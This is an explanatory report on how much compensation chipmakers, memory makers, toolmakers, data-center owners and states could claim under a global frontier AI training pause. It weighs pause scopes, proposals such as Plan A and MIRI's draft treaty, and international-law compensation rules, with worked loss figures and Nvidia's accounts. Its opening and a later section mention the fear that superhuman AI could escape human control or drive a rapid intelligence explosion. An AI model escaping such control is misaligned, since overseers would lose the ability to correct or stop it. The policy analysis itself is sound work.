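# Estimating the compensable economic losses from a global frontier AI training pause

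## What a training pause would stop and who would lose money

A frontier training pause is an agreement between governments to stop training artificial intelligence (AI) models more capable than the best existing ones, while the existing models stay in use. Researchers who fear that AI much smarter than people could escape human control have drafted several versions, usually with the United States and China as founding parties. No government has signed one. If governments did, companies that design or make AI chips, equip the chip factories, or own data centers could all lose business, and their host countries could lose exports and tax revenue. Any of them might ask for compensation. How much they could ask for depends first on whether the agreement stops only the training of new models or also the growth of the computing capacity behind them.

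### Training, inference and research compute

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, which are set through training. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data, measures the errors in its outputs, and adjusts the numbers to reduce them. In 2025, training one of the most powerful models took more than 100,000 specialized chips running for months, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

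Inference means running a trained model to answer users or do work for them. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, but a popular model runs in many copies at once, around the clock. Customers pay for inference. The developer and its investors fund training runs, which earn nothing by themselves, in the hope of selling better inference later.

Research compute is the capacity used for experiments, data generation and training runs rather than for serving customers. The economist Li Gan notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that research and customer service use the same chips, so capacity used for one is unavailable for the other. During a pause, chips that may no longer train frontier models could serve customers instead. If there is enough customer demand, the loss on existing chips could be much smaller than their purchase price.

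### How the money travels

The chain begins with model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend subscription revenue, usage fees and investors' money on computing capacity. Some developers own data centers, while others rent capacity from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft that run very large data centers.

The data-center owner's capital expenditure (capex) on buildings, power equipment and AI accelerators, which are chips designed for training and running models, comes before it can rent anything out. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common accelerators in mid-2025, cost around $30,000, and the largest data centers held hundreds of thousands of chips.

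Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Huawei is a leading designer in China. Nvidia pays a foundry, a factory that manufactures other companies' designs, to make its chips. For the most advanced processors, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Each processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the HBM market.

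Foundries and memory makers buy their equipment from toolmakers. The best known is ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The further a company is from the end customer, the more its sales depend on growth. AI developers earn money from current use, and data-center owners earn it from existing capacity. Accelerator designers mainly sell chips that add to that capacity, and toolmakers mainly sell the equipment used to expand chip production.

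A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the world owns 100 units of AI computing capacity, plans to double that within a year, and expects 10 units to wear out. Chipmakers then expect to sell 110 units. If an agreement holds the total at 100, they sell 10. Every data center in the world could go on running at full load and chip sales would still fall by 91%. The foundry, which had equipped itself to make 110, would need no new tools at all. (These numbers are illustrative; actual growth could be faster or slower.)

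### Three scopes

| Scope | What it forbids | New chips sold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training-only pause | Large training runs | Up to 110 units |
| Pause with a compute cap | Large training runs, and any growth in total AI computing capacity | 10 units |
| Pause with a production halt | Large training runs, and the making of new AI chips | None, once stocks run out |

A training-only pause would not ban chip sales. Nvidia could still sell every accelerator it had planned to sell, and buyers could install them all and use them for inference. If sales fell anyway, it would be because some customers no longer wanted the chips. That would be a real economic loss, but asking a government to compensate for lower demand is different from asking it to compensate for sales it has banned.

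Under a compute cap, the ban affects chipmakers, memory makers and, soon after, the companies that make chipmaking tools. Owners of existing data centers lose the right to train on their chips and to expand, but the rent on the chips they already have could rise if demand for inference keeps growing while supply stays fixed. Under a production halt, they also can't replace their chips, and some are left with half-finished buildings and no chips to install in them.

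### Plan A lets chip production grow

The best-known recent proposal is one of the narrower ones. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, and Axios first reported on it in *First look* (2026). It is a long scenario, with specific dates, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

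The plan includes two pauses. At the outset, according to the unofficial *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily pauses all new training runs. Training resumes after long negotiations, under rules that require frontier companies to open their algorithms to everyone. In 2035, according to Gan, the two countries pause again, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The first pause more closely matches a one-year pause.

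Chip production would continue throughout the pause. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would jointly control supply. They would tell the handful of companies that design and make AI chips to ship only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check. Existing chips would also move into licensed data centers. Owners would bear relocation and inspection costs, and chip companies would lose orders from buyers who cannot get a license. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, quotes a supplement to the plan in which the world's stock of compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, or about fivefold each year and more than a hundredfold over the three years.

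No accelerator designer would need compensation with sales like those, but they assume explosive economic growth and are a poor guide to orders in an ordinary year. A Semafor column argues more modestly that current models could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped today, but only with more data-center capacity. If so, the chip industry would still have plenty of business during a training-only pause. This is one columnist's judgment, and the data on how companies use their chips are better evidence.

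*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* does mention compensation, but for countries that host data centers. Each superpower builds its new data centers where its rival could easily seize or destroy them, China in Canada and America in Mongolia, to deter both from cheating. Both hosts are promised money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. Because this compensates states for accepting a burden, it is not a precedent for compensating companies that lose orders.

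### The draft superintelligence agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has gone further and written treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps developers count to measure training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Unlike the frontier training pause defined above, the agreement would stop companies from training models as good as today's best, and it might stay in force for decades.

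The draft allows factories to keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can follow each one from fabrication to a declared data center, and sales between member states have a presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues describe keeping the chips as a compromise. Decommissioning the world's existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them would make the agreement much safer, because a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the softer version to make the agreement politically viable and to preserve the safe use of existing models.

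The detailed articles are harder on the industry than that summary implies, and the burden falls unevenly along the chain:

- A factory that inspectors cannot yet monitor must stop making AI chips until they can.
- Chipmaking equipment gets no presumption of approval, even between members. Each transfer needs the consent of an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could hold up an ASML shipment to Taiwan.
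- Research into better AI chips, and into better ways of fabricating them, becomes either forbidden or subject to government supervision. Nvidia could sell this year's chip and still have trouble developing the next one.
- Where inspectors cannot be sure that a data center is obeying the rules, the owner must switch its AI hardware off.

That last rule could matter a lot in a pause of only one year. Alexander reports that the monitoring technology for Plan A's data centers would take one to two years to get ready. The MIRI draft also accepts human inspectors and cameras, so an owner wouldn't have to wait for the technology. But some chips could easily sit idle for part of the year while the two sides argued over what counts as proof.

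To keep any country from stockpiling chips, the draft also lets the Executive Council limit total annual production to a level that replaces aging chips and allows modest expansion. Such a limit would turn chip rules that resemble a training-only pause with heavy paperwork into something close to a pause with a compute cap. Almost all of the chipmakers' potential loss depends on this provision, which the Council could invoke after the treaty was in force.

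The articles on training, chips and chip production do not provide for payments to companies. The commentary suggests that the US government could gather scattered chips into monitored sites using the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay for private property it takes for public use. But it also says that governments need not take ownership of the chips, and that large data centers may stay in place and in private hands. An owner who keeps the chips but loses one use of them has a much less obvious claim to compensation than an owner whose chips the government takes.

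### Halting production altogether

If Anyone Builds It comes closest to proposing a plain production halt, though it presents its measures as first-draft ideas, not authoritative advice. It argues that because the supply chain contains so few companies, stopping the production of new AI chips would be simple, and monitoring a few key suppliers would be enough to prevent anyone from secretly replacing that production. Existing chips could keep running existing models under inspection, and factories that also make phone chips could keep making them.

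The MIRI draft includes a ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Its commentary acknowledges that the world would then lose whatever those chips could have done outside AI research. Plan A also describes a full shutdown, called Plan S, as an alternative. MIRI's Nate Soares, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written and thinks Plan S has a better chance.

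### Why some people want the wider scope

The main reason to seek a broader pause, despite its much higher cost, is that chips stockpiled during a training-only pause would remain after it ends or breaks down.

Gan turns this into a model. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop advancing. Either could cheat, so each must be able to spot a secret advance and answer it in time. Meanwhile computing capacity doubles every six months. By month 24 a cheater has 16 times as many chips' worth of capacity as at the start and, because Gan assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of compute, four times the research capacity. The gap in capability has not changed, but the follower could now close it sooner. At the start of the pause it would need 12 months. By month 24 it would need 5.74. (The time does not fall by a factor of four, because at first most of the follower's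 progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and extra chips do not speed that up.)

As the time available to respond shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, and eventually it costs more than cooperation is worth. In Gan's example, the two countries reach that point at month 18.9 of the pause, when the response time falls to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the first day. Safety research that both sides carry out and verify delays it to month 25.5. A compute cap would address the cause, since in this model the response time shrinks only because capacity grows.

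Davidson worries that if a pause deal collapsed, the computing capacity built in the meantime would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. His essay uses Plan A's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it about 25 times faster. Davidson would start by banning the construction of new computing capacity and chip factories, because governments can lift such a ban later, whereas few would agree to destroy data centers that had become hugely valuable. A construction ban would also require less compensation, because forgoing unbuilt capacity costs less than giving up capacity that somebody has already paid for. Davidson is tentative about these views and grants that adding compute is probably a safer way to improve AI than improving its software.

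For a pause of one year with a known end date, neither argument seems to me-too strong a reason to touch the chips.

Both are weak grounds for a cap over so short a period. Gan's agreement holds until month 18.9, well after such a pause would end. By Davidson's rule, one year of growth at Plan A's pace would make a later intelligence explosion about three times faster, which is not trivial but is far less than 25 times. Gan's numbers are illustrative, though, and sensitive to assumptions. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, which is already inside the danger zone. The case for stopping chip production is also much stronger over decades, which is the length of pause its supporters mostly have in mind.

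### Why the total has to come from parts

Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their agreement but give no figure for them. A single figure would mean little without a stated scope, because the same treaty language on training is compatible with 110 units of chip sales or with none.

An estimate therefore has to treat each part of the supply chain separately. For accelerators, memory and lithography tools, the loss is the profit that the forbidden sales would have brought. For data centers, it is the value that existing chips would lose after as many as possible had been moved to inference. The known end date reduces all of these losses, because a buyer who expects training to resume in twelve months has a reason to postpone an order instead of canceling it.

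## Which losses could be claimed and how to count them once

An economic loss is compensable only when a legal or treaty rule requires someone to pay for it. Depending on which existing rule applied, the owner of a chip factory left idle for a year could claim lost profits, the cost of refitting a production line, or nothing. No court has applied any of these rules to an AI pause, but they are still useful reference points because governments negotiating compensation would probably start from rules they have already accepted elsewhere.

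### Full reparation

The most generous rule comes from a dispute over a nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia, which Poland took over from its German owners in 1922. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that a state that acts illegally must undo the consequences as far as it can, putting the victim where it would probably have been without the illegal act (passage reproduced by Trans-Lex). If the state can't return the property, it must pay what the property is worth, plus damages for any remaining loss.

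The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the United Nations, later turned this principle into articles. Article 36 of its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) requires the responsible state to pay for "any financially assessable damage including loss of profits insofar as it is established". A later United Nations text on compensation describes the articles as reflecting customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, and notes that Article 36 states a general principle without detailed criteria. The words "financially assessable" exclude insults to a state's dignity, as Oyarzabal (2026) recalled in a July statement on compensation.

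Many awards have been kept down because claimants must prove their lost profits. According to the International Law Commission, tribunals have awarded lost profits less often than losses already incurred, and have usually wanted either a contract or a long record of dealings. The UN Compensation Commission, which handled claims arising from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, asked for clear and convincing evidence that a business was profitable and would have stayed so. The tribunal in *Asian Agricultural Products* rejected a new company's claim for lost profits because the company had no record of earnings. An accelerator designer with signed orders and years of profits would therefore have a good claim to lost profits. A startup that had hoped to ship its first chip during the pause would have a weak claim, and a developer claiming the profits of a model it had not yet trained would have an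 even weaker one.

Remoteness also limits which losses can be claimed. Different tribunals have asked whether the harm was direct, whether the state could have foreseen it, or whether it was the kind of harm the broken rule was meant to prevent. This matters most for a training-only pause, where a chipmaker's claim would rest on weaker demand. Such a claim would be hard to win but not hopeless. One panel of the UN Compensation Commission found that a decline in business was compensable even though the claimants' property was undamaged and they had stayed open throughout.

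Data-center owners could cite older cases about ships. In one, revolutionaries in Panama seized an American vessel, the *Montijo*, and the umpire allowed a sum for each day of lost use. An owner who keeps a data center but is barred from training on it for a year suffers a similar temporary loss of use. The natural measure is the income lost over that year. Awarding the full price of the building and its chips would far overcompensate the owner.

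### Why an agreed pause is not a wrongful act

All of this applies only if a state has broken an international obligation. A government that orders its companies to stop training because it has signed a treaty is fulfilling its obligation. Under Article 20, if a state validly consents to another state's conduct, that conduct is not wrongful toward it as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. South Korea, for example, could not join a pause with a compute cap and then demand full reparation from the United States for respecting the cap.

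Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise treats such a pause as an ordinary treaty that states choose to enter, perhaps for a fixed term. Under the general law of treaties, states could end or leave it as its provisions allow, or at any time if all parties agreed.

The Chorzów court distinguished lawful from unlawful acts because, if a state paid the same amount for both, they would become "indistinguishable in so far as their financial results are concerned". The International Law Commission recognizes that a state may also have to pay for lawful conduct, such as taking property for a public purpose, but it leaves those payments to other rules. Full reparation is therefore an upper reference point for an agreed pause, not an amount that companies or states could demand as a right.

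It could still become a right in some circumstances:

- A party that secretly kept training would be breaking the treaty, and could owe reparation to the others for the harm this caused.
- Consent obtained by coercion is not valid. If Washington and Beijing forced a smaller chipmaking country to sign, that country might later argue that it had never really agreed.
- A country outside the pause has consented to nothing. If stopping its chip purchases breached an existing trade treaty, it could claim under that treaty.

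In the last case, the pausing states might plead necessity, arguing that they had to break the obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent danger. Even if this excused the breach, they might still owe compensation, because Article 27 leaves open whether a state that pleads necessity must compensate for material losses. Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, but accepted that it would have to compensate its partner anyway.

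Drafters could avoid much of this uncertainty by putting the rules on payment in the treaty. States are generally free to specify the consequences of a breach and exclude those that would ordinarily apply. But the treaty would need to mention companies explicitly, because the Commission's rules on reparation do not address any rights that companies hold directly. Lawyers could still be arguing after the pause ends over whether a government's signature also ends its companies' claims under investment treaties.

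### Compensation for expropriation

Investment treaties protect companies that invest in foreign countries. If the host state expropriates an investment, it must pay compensation, usually the fair market value, even when the taking is lawful. The International Law Commission quotes the Energy Charter Treaty, which sets the value of energy investments at the time immediately before the expropriation. An expert in one Iranian case described fair market value as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when both are well informed and neither is under duress.

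The valuation date could change the figure a lot. Negotiations over a pause would take months and would surely leak, so the prices of AI assets would fall well before anyone signed. World Bank guidelines deal with this by valuing the asset just before the taking, or just before the decision to take it became public. Chorzów supports a later date for unlawful takings, since the court valued the factory at the time of payment. Owners would prefer the earlier date if their accelerators were losing value quickly, and the later one if their chips had become scarce and expensive during the pause.

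Market value already includes the profits that a buyer would expect, so an owner who receives it usually can't claim those profits as well. Tribunals have disagreed about how much to award beyond market value. Some have awarded lost profits only for unlawful takings, while others, as in *Starrett Housing*, have awarded them without distinguishing lawful from unlawful takings. A business that has not yet proved it can operate usually gets only what its separate assets would sell for. The owner of a half-finished data center might therefore receive only the value of the land, the concrete shell and the connection to the power grid.

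A bigger problem for most claimants is showing that an expropriation occurred. Tribunals generally look for a near-total loss of value or control, but owners would keep their factories and chips, continue using them for permitted work, and regain the other uses after twelve months. A production halt could come close to that standard for a plant that makes only AI chips, though the known end date would weaken even that owner's claim.

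Investment treaties also don't protect many of the companies that have the most at stake. Nvidia is an American company, so it can't use one against the United States and would have to rely on domestic law such as the Takings Clause. An exporter that only has customers in a country may have no investment there that a treaty would cover.

### Agreed incremental cost

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, pays for compliance rather than for losses. Its *Article 10*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, sets up a fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of eligible developing countries. Incremental costs are the extra costs of complying, minus any savings. "Agreed" means that the amount comes from negotiation over projects and criteria, rather than from claimants proving it in court.

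The costs listed in UNEP's *Annex VIII* include converting factories, retraining workers, paying for patents and running the new process where that is more expensive. The fund can also pay for productive capacity that its owner must retire early or leave idle. Before it does, the project's assessors must consider other uses for the plant, subtract savings case by case, and check that no cost has been counted twice. Recurring costs qualify only for a transition period.

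Profits on forgone sales are not on the list. The principles mention avoiding deindustrialization and the loss of export revenue as things to consider when choosing a project, without committing the fund to replace that revenue. The list is indicative, so the fund's Executive Committee may accept other costs that fit its criteria.

For AI chips, this would mean paying to convert memory lines, to maintain idle equipment and perhaps to move accelerators to inspected sites. The annex also mentions cut-off dates for idle capacity. A pause would need a cut-off date because, without one, a company could order a factory during the negotiations and then claim compensation from the fund for not using it.

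Negotiators could not copy the Protocol unchanged, because developed countries pay into its fund and only developing countries draw on it. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States would all have large losses under a production halt, but under those rules they would have to pay into the fund and could not claim from it.

### No compensation for regulation in good faith

Governments routinely restrict profitable activities without compensating the companies affected. Under an annex to the United States' 2012 model investment treaty, a nondiscriminatory rule that protects public welfare, including health and safety, is not an indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances. There is a strong case for treating a pause this way, because its purpose would be public safety, it would apply to domestic and foreign companies alike, and owners would keep their property.

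*Methanex v. United States* shows what this could mean for suppliers. California had banned MTBE, a gasoline additive that was contaminating groundwater. Methanex, a Canadian company, sold methanol to MTBE producers, much as a memory maker sells to an accelerator designer. It sought about $970 million, and in 2005 the tribunal dismissed the whole claim.

The tribunal did leave room for claims by investors to whom the government had made specific commitments. A chipmaker that built a factory in return for a written promise that it could operate or export freely would have a better case than one that simply expected the law to stay the same. Discrimination would also help a claimant. If a compute cap allowed one country's chipmakers to keep selling replacements while shutting out a foreign rival, the rival could argue that the rule served industrial policy more than safety.

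### One factory under four rules

Suppose that a production halt costs a memory maker $9 billion of profit on HBM. It spends $1 billion to switch its lines to ordinary memory and earns $4 billion from that instead. (These numbers, like the others in the worked examples below, are invented for illustration.)

| Rule | What the memory maker could claim |
|---|---|
| Full reparation | $6 billion: the $9 billion lost, minus $4 billion earned, plus $1 billion to convert |
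| Expropriation | Nothing, since it keeps a working factory |
| Agreed incremental cost | Up to $1 billion, or nothing if the new earnings count as savings |
| Good-faith regulation | Nothing |

The expropriation rule is normally more generous than the incremental-cost rule, but it has a threshold. A factory owner just below the threshold gets nothing, while one just above it might get the market value of the whole plant. Negotiators who wanted to pay for moderate, temporary losses would probably find incremental cost easier to use.

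### What a seller lost

A company that sells chips, memory or tools has lost profit, and its claim under full reparation is

**Seller's claim = sum over all years t of (baseline profit in year t − profit under the pause in year t) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ**

The baseline is what would have happened without the pause, t is zero in the first year, and r is the discount rate, which reduces later sums to what they are worth today. The parties to a claim could dispute each part of the formula.

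A company's reported profit can understate its loss from a pause. A chipmaker with $100 billion of sales might spend $50 billion on parts and materials and $20 billion on staff and buildings, leaving a profit of $30 billion. If sales stop, it no longer buys parts and materials but still pays for staff and buildings, so it loses $20 billion instead of making $30 billion. The pause has cost it $50 billion. Laying off staff would reduce the claim, but that might be unwise for a pause of only one year.

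The UN Compensation Commission told its panels to value businesses on past performance, not forecasts. The choice of baseline makes little difference in a stable industry but a large one in an industry that doubles every year. If a company made $50 billion last year, expected $100 billion this year and actually makes $10 billion, its loss is $90 billion against its forecast but only $40 billion against its record. The company would argue that its order book proves the forecast, and whoever is paying would reply that customers cancel orders in a downturn, even without a treaty.

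AI spending might also have fallen for other reasons. The International Law Commission reports that tribunals do not usually reduce reparation just because another cause contributed to the harm, unless part of the harm can be traced to that cause alone. A government that blamed half of a sales slump on a bursting bubble would need evidence of what demand would have been without the pause.

*Years.* The sum has to include years after the pause, because some of the lost orders will come back. Suppose again that the chipmaker loses $50 billion of profit in the first year, and that the discount rate is 10%. If none of that profit is recovered, the claim is $50 billion. If half of it arrives a year late, the claim falls to about $27 billion, and if all of it does, to about $4.5 billion. Finke points out that developers who are confident that a pause will expire could use it to prepare to expand,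 which would include ordering chips. But factories may not be able to make two years' worth of chips in one year, so full recovery is a best case.

### What an owner lost

For someone who already owns a data center or a factory, the question is how much less the asset is worth:

**Owner's claim = baseline value of the asset − its value in the best permitted use**

Stranded capital is the difference between what an asset would have earned from training and what it can earn from other uses during the pause. If a data center would have earned $30 billion from training during the year, after running costs, and can earn $24 billion from inference, its owner has lost $6 billion. The purchase price matters only as rough evidence of what the asset was worth.

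Under a compute cap, the owner's calculated loss might be negative. If a shortage of chips raises the income from inference to $35 billion, the owner gains $5 billion and has no claim. Nobody would necessarily collect that gain, so a fund that compensates everyone who loses, without charging those who gain, can pay out more than the world as a whole has lost.

Book values have the advantage that auditors have already checked them and nobody produced them for the claim. The International Law Commission notes that tribunals have used them, but that they rely on historical costs and can undervalue a business. For accelerators, book values could easily be too high if a company writes its chips off over six years and buyers stop wanting them after four.

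### Losses that the claimant could have avoided

The owner's formula is based on the best permitted use of the chips, whatever use the owner chooses. An owner who turned the chips off for the year, in protest or in the hope of a larger payment, would lose $30 billion but could claim only $6 billion.

Under what lawyers call the duty to mitigate, victims can't recover losses that reasonable steps would have prevented. The International Law Commission explains that this isn't strictly a duty, since nobody can sue a victim for failing to mitigate. The rule applies even to wholly innocent victims of illegal acts, so companies affected by a lawful pause could hardly expect easier treatment.

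Reasonable steps for sellers would include offering finished accelerators to customers who are still allowed to use them, cancelling orders for parts they no longer need, and switching production lines to other products where they can. A memory maker that left a convertible line idle would have trouble claiming the full loss. A toolmaker would not be expected to design a new product in twelve months.

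Claimants can include reasonable mitigation expenses, even if the mitigation fails. The Commission's examples include the costs of storing goods and of reselling them at a loss. This rule is also a reason to announce the pause's end date early and clearly. A company that knows it will resume production in a year can decide whether to convert a line or keep it ready. Without a date, either choice could be reasonable, and the fund might have to pay one company for converting its line and another for keeping its line ready.

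### Counting each dollar once

Headline figures for an industry's losses often come from adding up sales, which counts the same money repeatedly in a supply chain. Suppose a production halt cancels a new data center on which a hyperscaler would have spent $100 billion, with $60 billion going to accelerators and $40 billion to buildings and power equipment. Out of its $60 billion, the accelerator designer would have paid $15 billion to a memory maker and $10 billion to a foundry, and the foundry would have spent $4 billion of its $10 billion on tools.

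| Company | Lost sales | Payments to others in the table that it no longer makes | Other costs that it avoids | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator designer | $60 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion | $30 billion |
| Memory maker | $15 billion | none | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| Foundry | $10 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Toolmaker | $4 billion | none | $2 billion | $2 billion |
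| Builders and power suppliers | $40 billion | none | $35 billion | $5 billion |
| **Total** | **$129 billion** | **$29 billion** | **$50 billion** | **$50 billion** |

Add the hyperscaler's canceled $100 billion to the suppliers' lost sales of $129 billion and the "loss" comes to $229 billion, for a project that would have cost $100 billion. The $15 billion of memory is in there three times: once as memory, once inside the accelerators and once inside the data center. The tools are in there four times. Counting profits instead of sales removes the duplication, and leaves $50 billion. (A real foundry would spread the cost of a tool over several years of chips, which changes the timing but not the principle.)

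The $50 billion of other avoided costs would have gone to workers and to suppliers further up the supply chain, some of whom would also lose income. If a treaty covered them, their losses would be counted the same way, as the income each would have kept after paying their own avoidable costs.

The hyperscaler still has the $100 billion it would have spent on the data center, so that sum is not a loss. Its loss is the amount by which the value of the data center's future income would have exceeded that spending. If that income would have been worth $110 billion today, the hyperscaler has lost $10 billion, and the total for the whole chain is $60 billion. If it would have been worth only $90 billion, because the company was about to overbuild, the pause has saved the hyperscaler $10 billion, which it would probably leave out of its claim.

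Other ways of counting twice are easier to miss:

- A fall in a company's share price is largely the market's estimate of its lost future profits. Adding the two together pays for the same profits twice.
- The same goes for an owner who claims both a year's lost rent and the drop in the data center's value that the lost rent causes. The International Law Commission warns about this overlap between the value of a business and its expected profits. It also rules out interest on capital over a period for which the claimant already receives the profits from that capital.
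- If the hyperscaler pays the chip designer a $20 billion cancellation fee, its own loss rises by $20 billion and the designer's falls by $20 billion. The total stays the same, provided that the designer reports the fee.

### Money already spent and money not yet spent

The loss a claimant can suffer on a dollar of capex therefore depends heavily on whether it was spent before the pause began. A company that has already bought an accelerator can lose up to the accelerator's value, less whatever it can still earn. If the money is only in next year's budget, the company keeps it and loses at most the return above the cost of capital.

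Signed contracts fall in between. The buyer may have paid deposits that it can't recover, or may owe rent on a building even if it has no chips to put inside. A ban can also change what the contract requires. The Commission cites cases arising from the Iranian revolution in which *force majeure*, an event beyond the parties' control, suspended their contractual obligations. If a pause had that effect, buyers would escape some payments and sellers would lose protection they thought they had. They would then dispute who bears the loss, but this would not increase the total.

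Half-finished projects combine past and future spending. Suppose a company has spent $60 billion on a site and needs another $40 billion to finish it, after which it would be worth $110 billion. The unfinished site is worth $70 billion today, which is the finished value minus the remaining spending. If a production halt delays completion by a year, the site's value falls to about $64 billion at a 10% discount rate, or $62 billion after $2 billion of upkeep. The owner has lost around $8 billion, much less than the $60 billion already spent. Adding the $40 billion that the owner hasn't spent yet would be a mistake.

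This example depends heavily on the known end date. If the owner thought the pause might last ten years, the best permitted use might be to sell the land and transformers, and most of the $60 billion could be lost.

### Claims by companies and claims by states

Governments would have losses of their own. In a draft report from the same session, the International Law Commission (2001) separates damage to the state itself, such as damage to its property or the cost of responding to a wrong, from damage to its citizens and companies. A state can claim for damage to its citizens and companies through diplomatic protection, which means bringing a claim against another state on their behalf. When a state claims for a company's loss this way, the company should not collect for the same loss elsewhere.

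Lost tax revenue is the easiest state loss to count twice. Suppose a chipmaker loses $30 billion of taxable profit in a country with a 20% tax on profits. The company loses $24 billion after tax, and the government loses $6 billion in revenue. If a fund pays the company the full $30 billion and the government taxes the payment as income, the government recovers its $6 billion through that tax. It has a separate claim only if the fund covers just the company's after-tax loss, or if the payment is tax-free.

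Even without overlap, states have struggled to recover lost revenue. After Guinea illegally detained the *Saiga*, a ship registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a tribunal awarded over $2 million for damage to the ship, detention of the crew and other losses. But it rejected Saint Vincent's claim for lost registration fees for lack of evidence, and its claim for officials' time because dealing with such incidents was part of their normal work. A finance ministry seeking compensation for a year of weaker tax receipts would need much better records, and probably a treaty clause entitling it to payment.

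Exports are an even less reliable measure. If the foundry in the table exports its $10 billion of chips and imports the $4 billion of tools and $2 billion of materials, losing those sales reduces its country's exports by $10 billion but national income by only $4 billion. This is the same $4 billion that the foundry would claim.

Layoffs add to the total loss. When a factory lays off its workers, they lose wages until they find other work, and the state loses income tax and pays unemployment benefits. The lost wages aren't part of the company's lost profit, because the company has stopped paying them. If it keeps the workers on, their wages become part of the company's claim instead. Unemployment benefits make up for part of a worker's lost wages, so a fund that paid workers their full lost wages and also repaid the state for the benefits would be paying for some of the same income twice.

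For negotiators, the more important distinction may be between payments inside a country and payments across a border. If the United States compensated Nvidia, money would move from American taxpayers to Nvidia's shareholders, and the country as a whole would recover little of its loss. Payments from the United States and China to South Korea or the Netherlands would shift the burden between countries, and these are the payments a reluctant government would demand before signing. States have often settled large numbers of claims with a single lump sum, which the receiving government then divides among its companies and citizens. A lump sum would also be convenient for an AI pause, but each government would bring its own estimate of its losses, and some would probably have reached theirs by adding up sales.

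## Lost sales of AI accelerators

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI accelerators, so the size of this part of the claim depends mainly on its accounts. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about double that of a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that, or about 93% according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Net income was $65.3 billion.

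### From Nvidia's sales to its loss

Four quarters like that would bring in $430 billion from data centers and leave $261 billion of net income. (These and the other yearly sums below are calculated from Nvidia's quarterly figures.) If sales stopped completely, the net income figure would be closer to what Nvidia could claim, because it wouldn't have to buy memory or pay a foundry for chips it didn't sell.

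Net income still isn't quite the right measure. It understates the loss because it excludes the tax Nvidia would have paid on the lost profit and subtracts staff costs, most of which would continue without the sales. Nvidia's operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, and research and development made up 84% of operating expenses in the quarter before. But net income also includes profit from outside the company's data-center business, most of which would continue, so it overstates that part of the loss.

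| Step | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Net income | 261 |
| Add tax, after removing investment and other income | +49 |
| Add operating expenses that would continue | +37 |
| Remove gross profit from outside data centers | −25 |
| **Lost profit if all data-center sales stopped** | **322** |

The result equals Nvidia's gross profit on data-center sales, or sales minus the cost of producing what it sold. The estimate assumes that data-center products earn the company's average gross margin of 74.8%, that Nvidia could avoid all its production costs, and that it would keep all its staff. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, but $322 billion is a better starting point than either of the two headline numbers.

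Investment income needs care because Nvidia owns large stakes in other companies. Nvidia (2026) reported gains on shares of $7.8 billion for the quarter to July 26 and $23.7 billion for the half-year. Its public and private shareholdings were worth about $94 billion. A pause would probably reduce the value of many of them, but that reduction would largely reflect the lost profits of other AI companies, which could claim for those profits themselves.

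Unsold stock could add to the loss. Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory in July, valued at cost. The calculation above treats production costs as avoidable, but Nvidia has already paid for these parts and chips. They would add nothing to the loss if Nvidia could sell them at full price a year later, but about $16 billion if a newer generation made half of them worthless. Nvidia has faced this risk before, taking a $4.5 billion charge after a 2025 export restriction on one of its chips for China, according to notes on the *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*.

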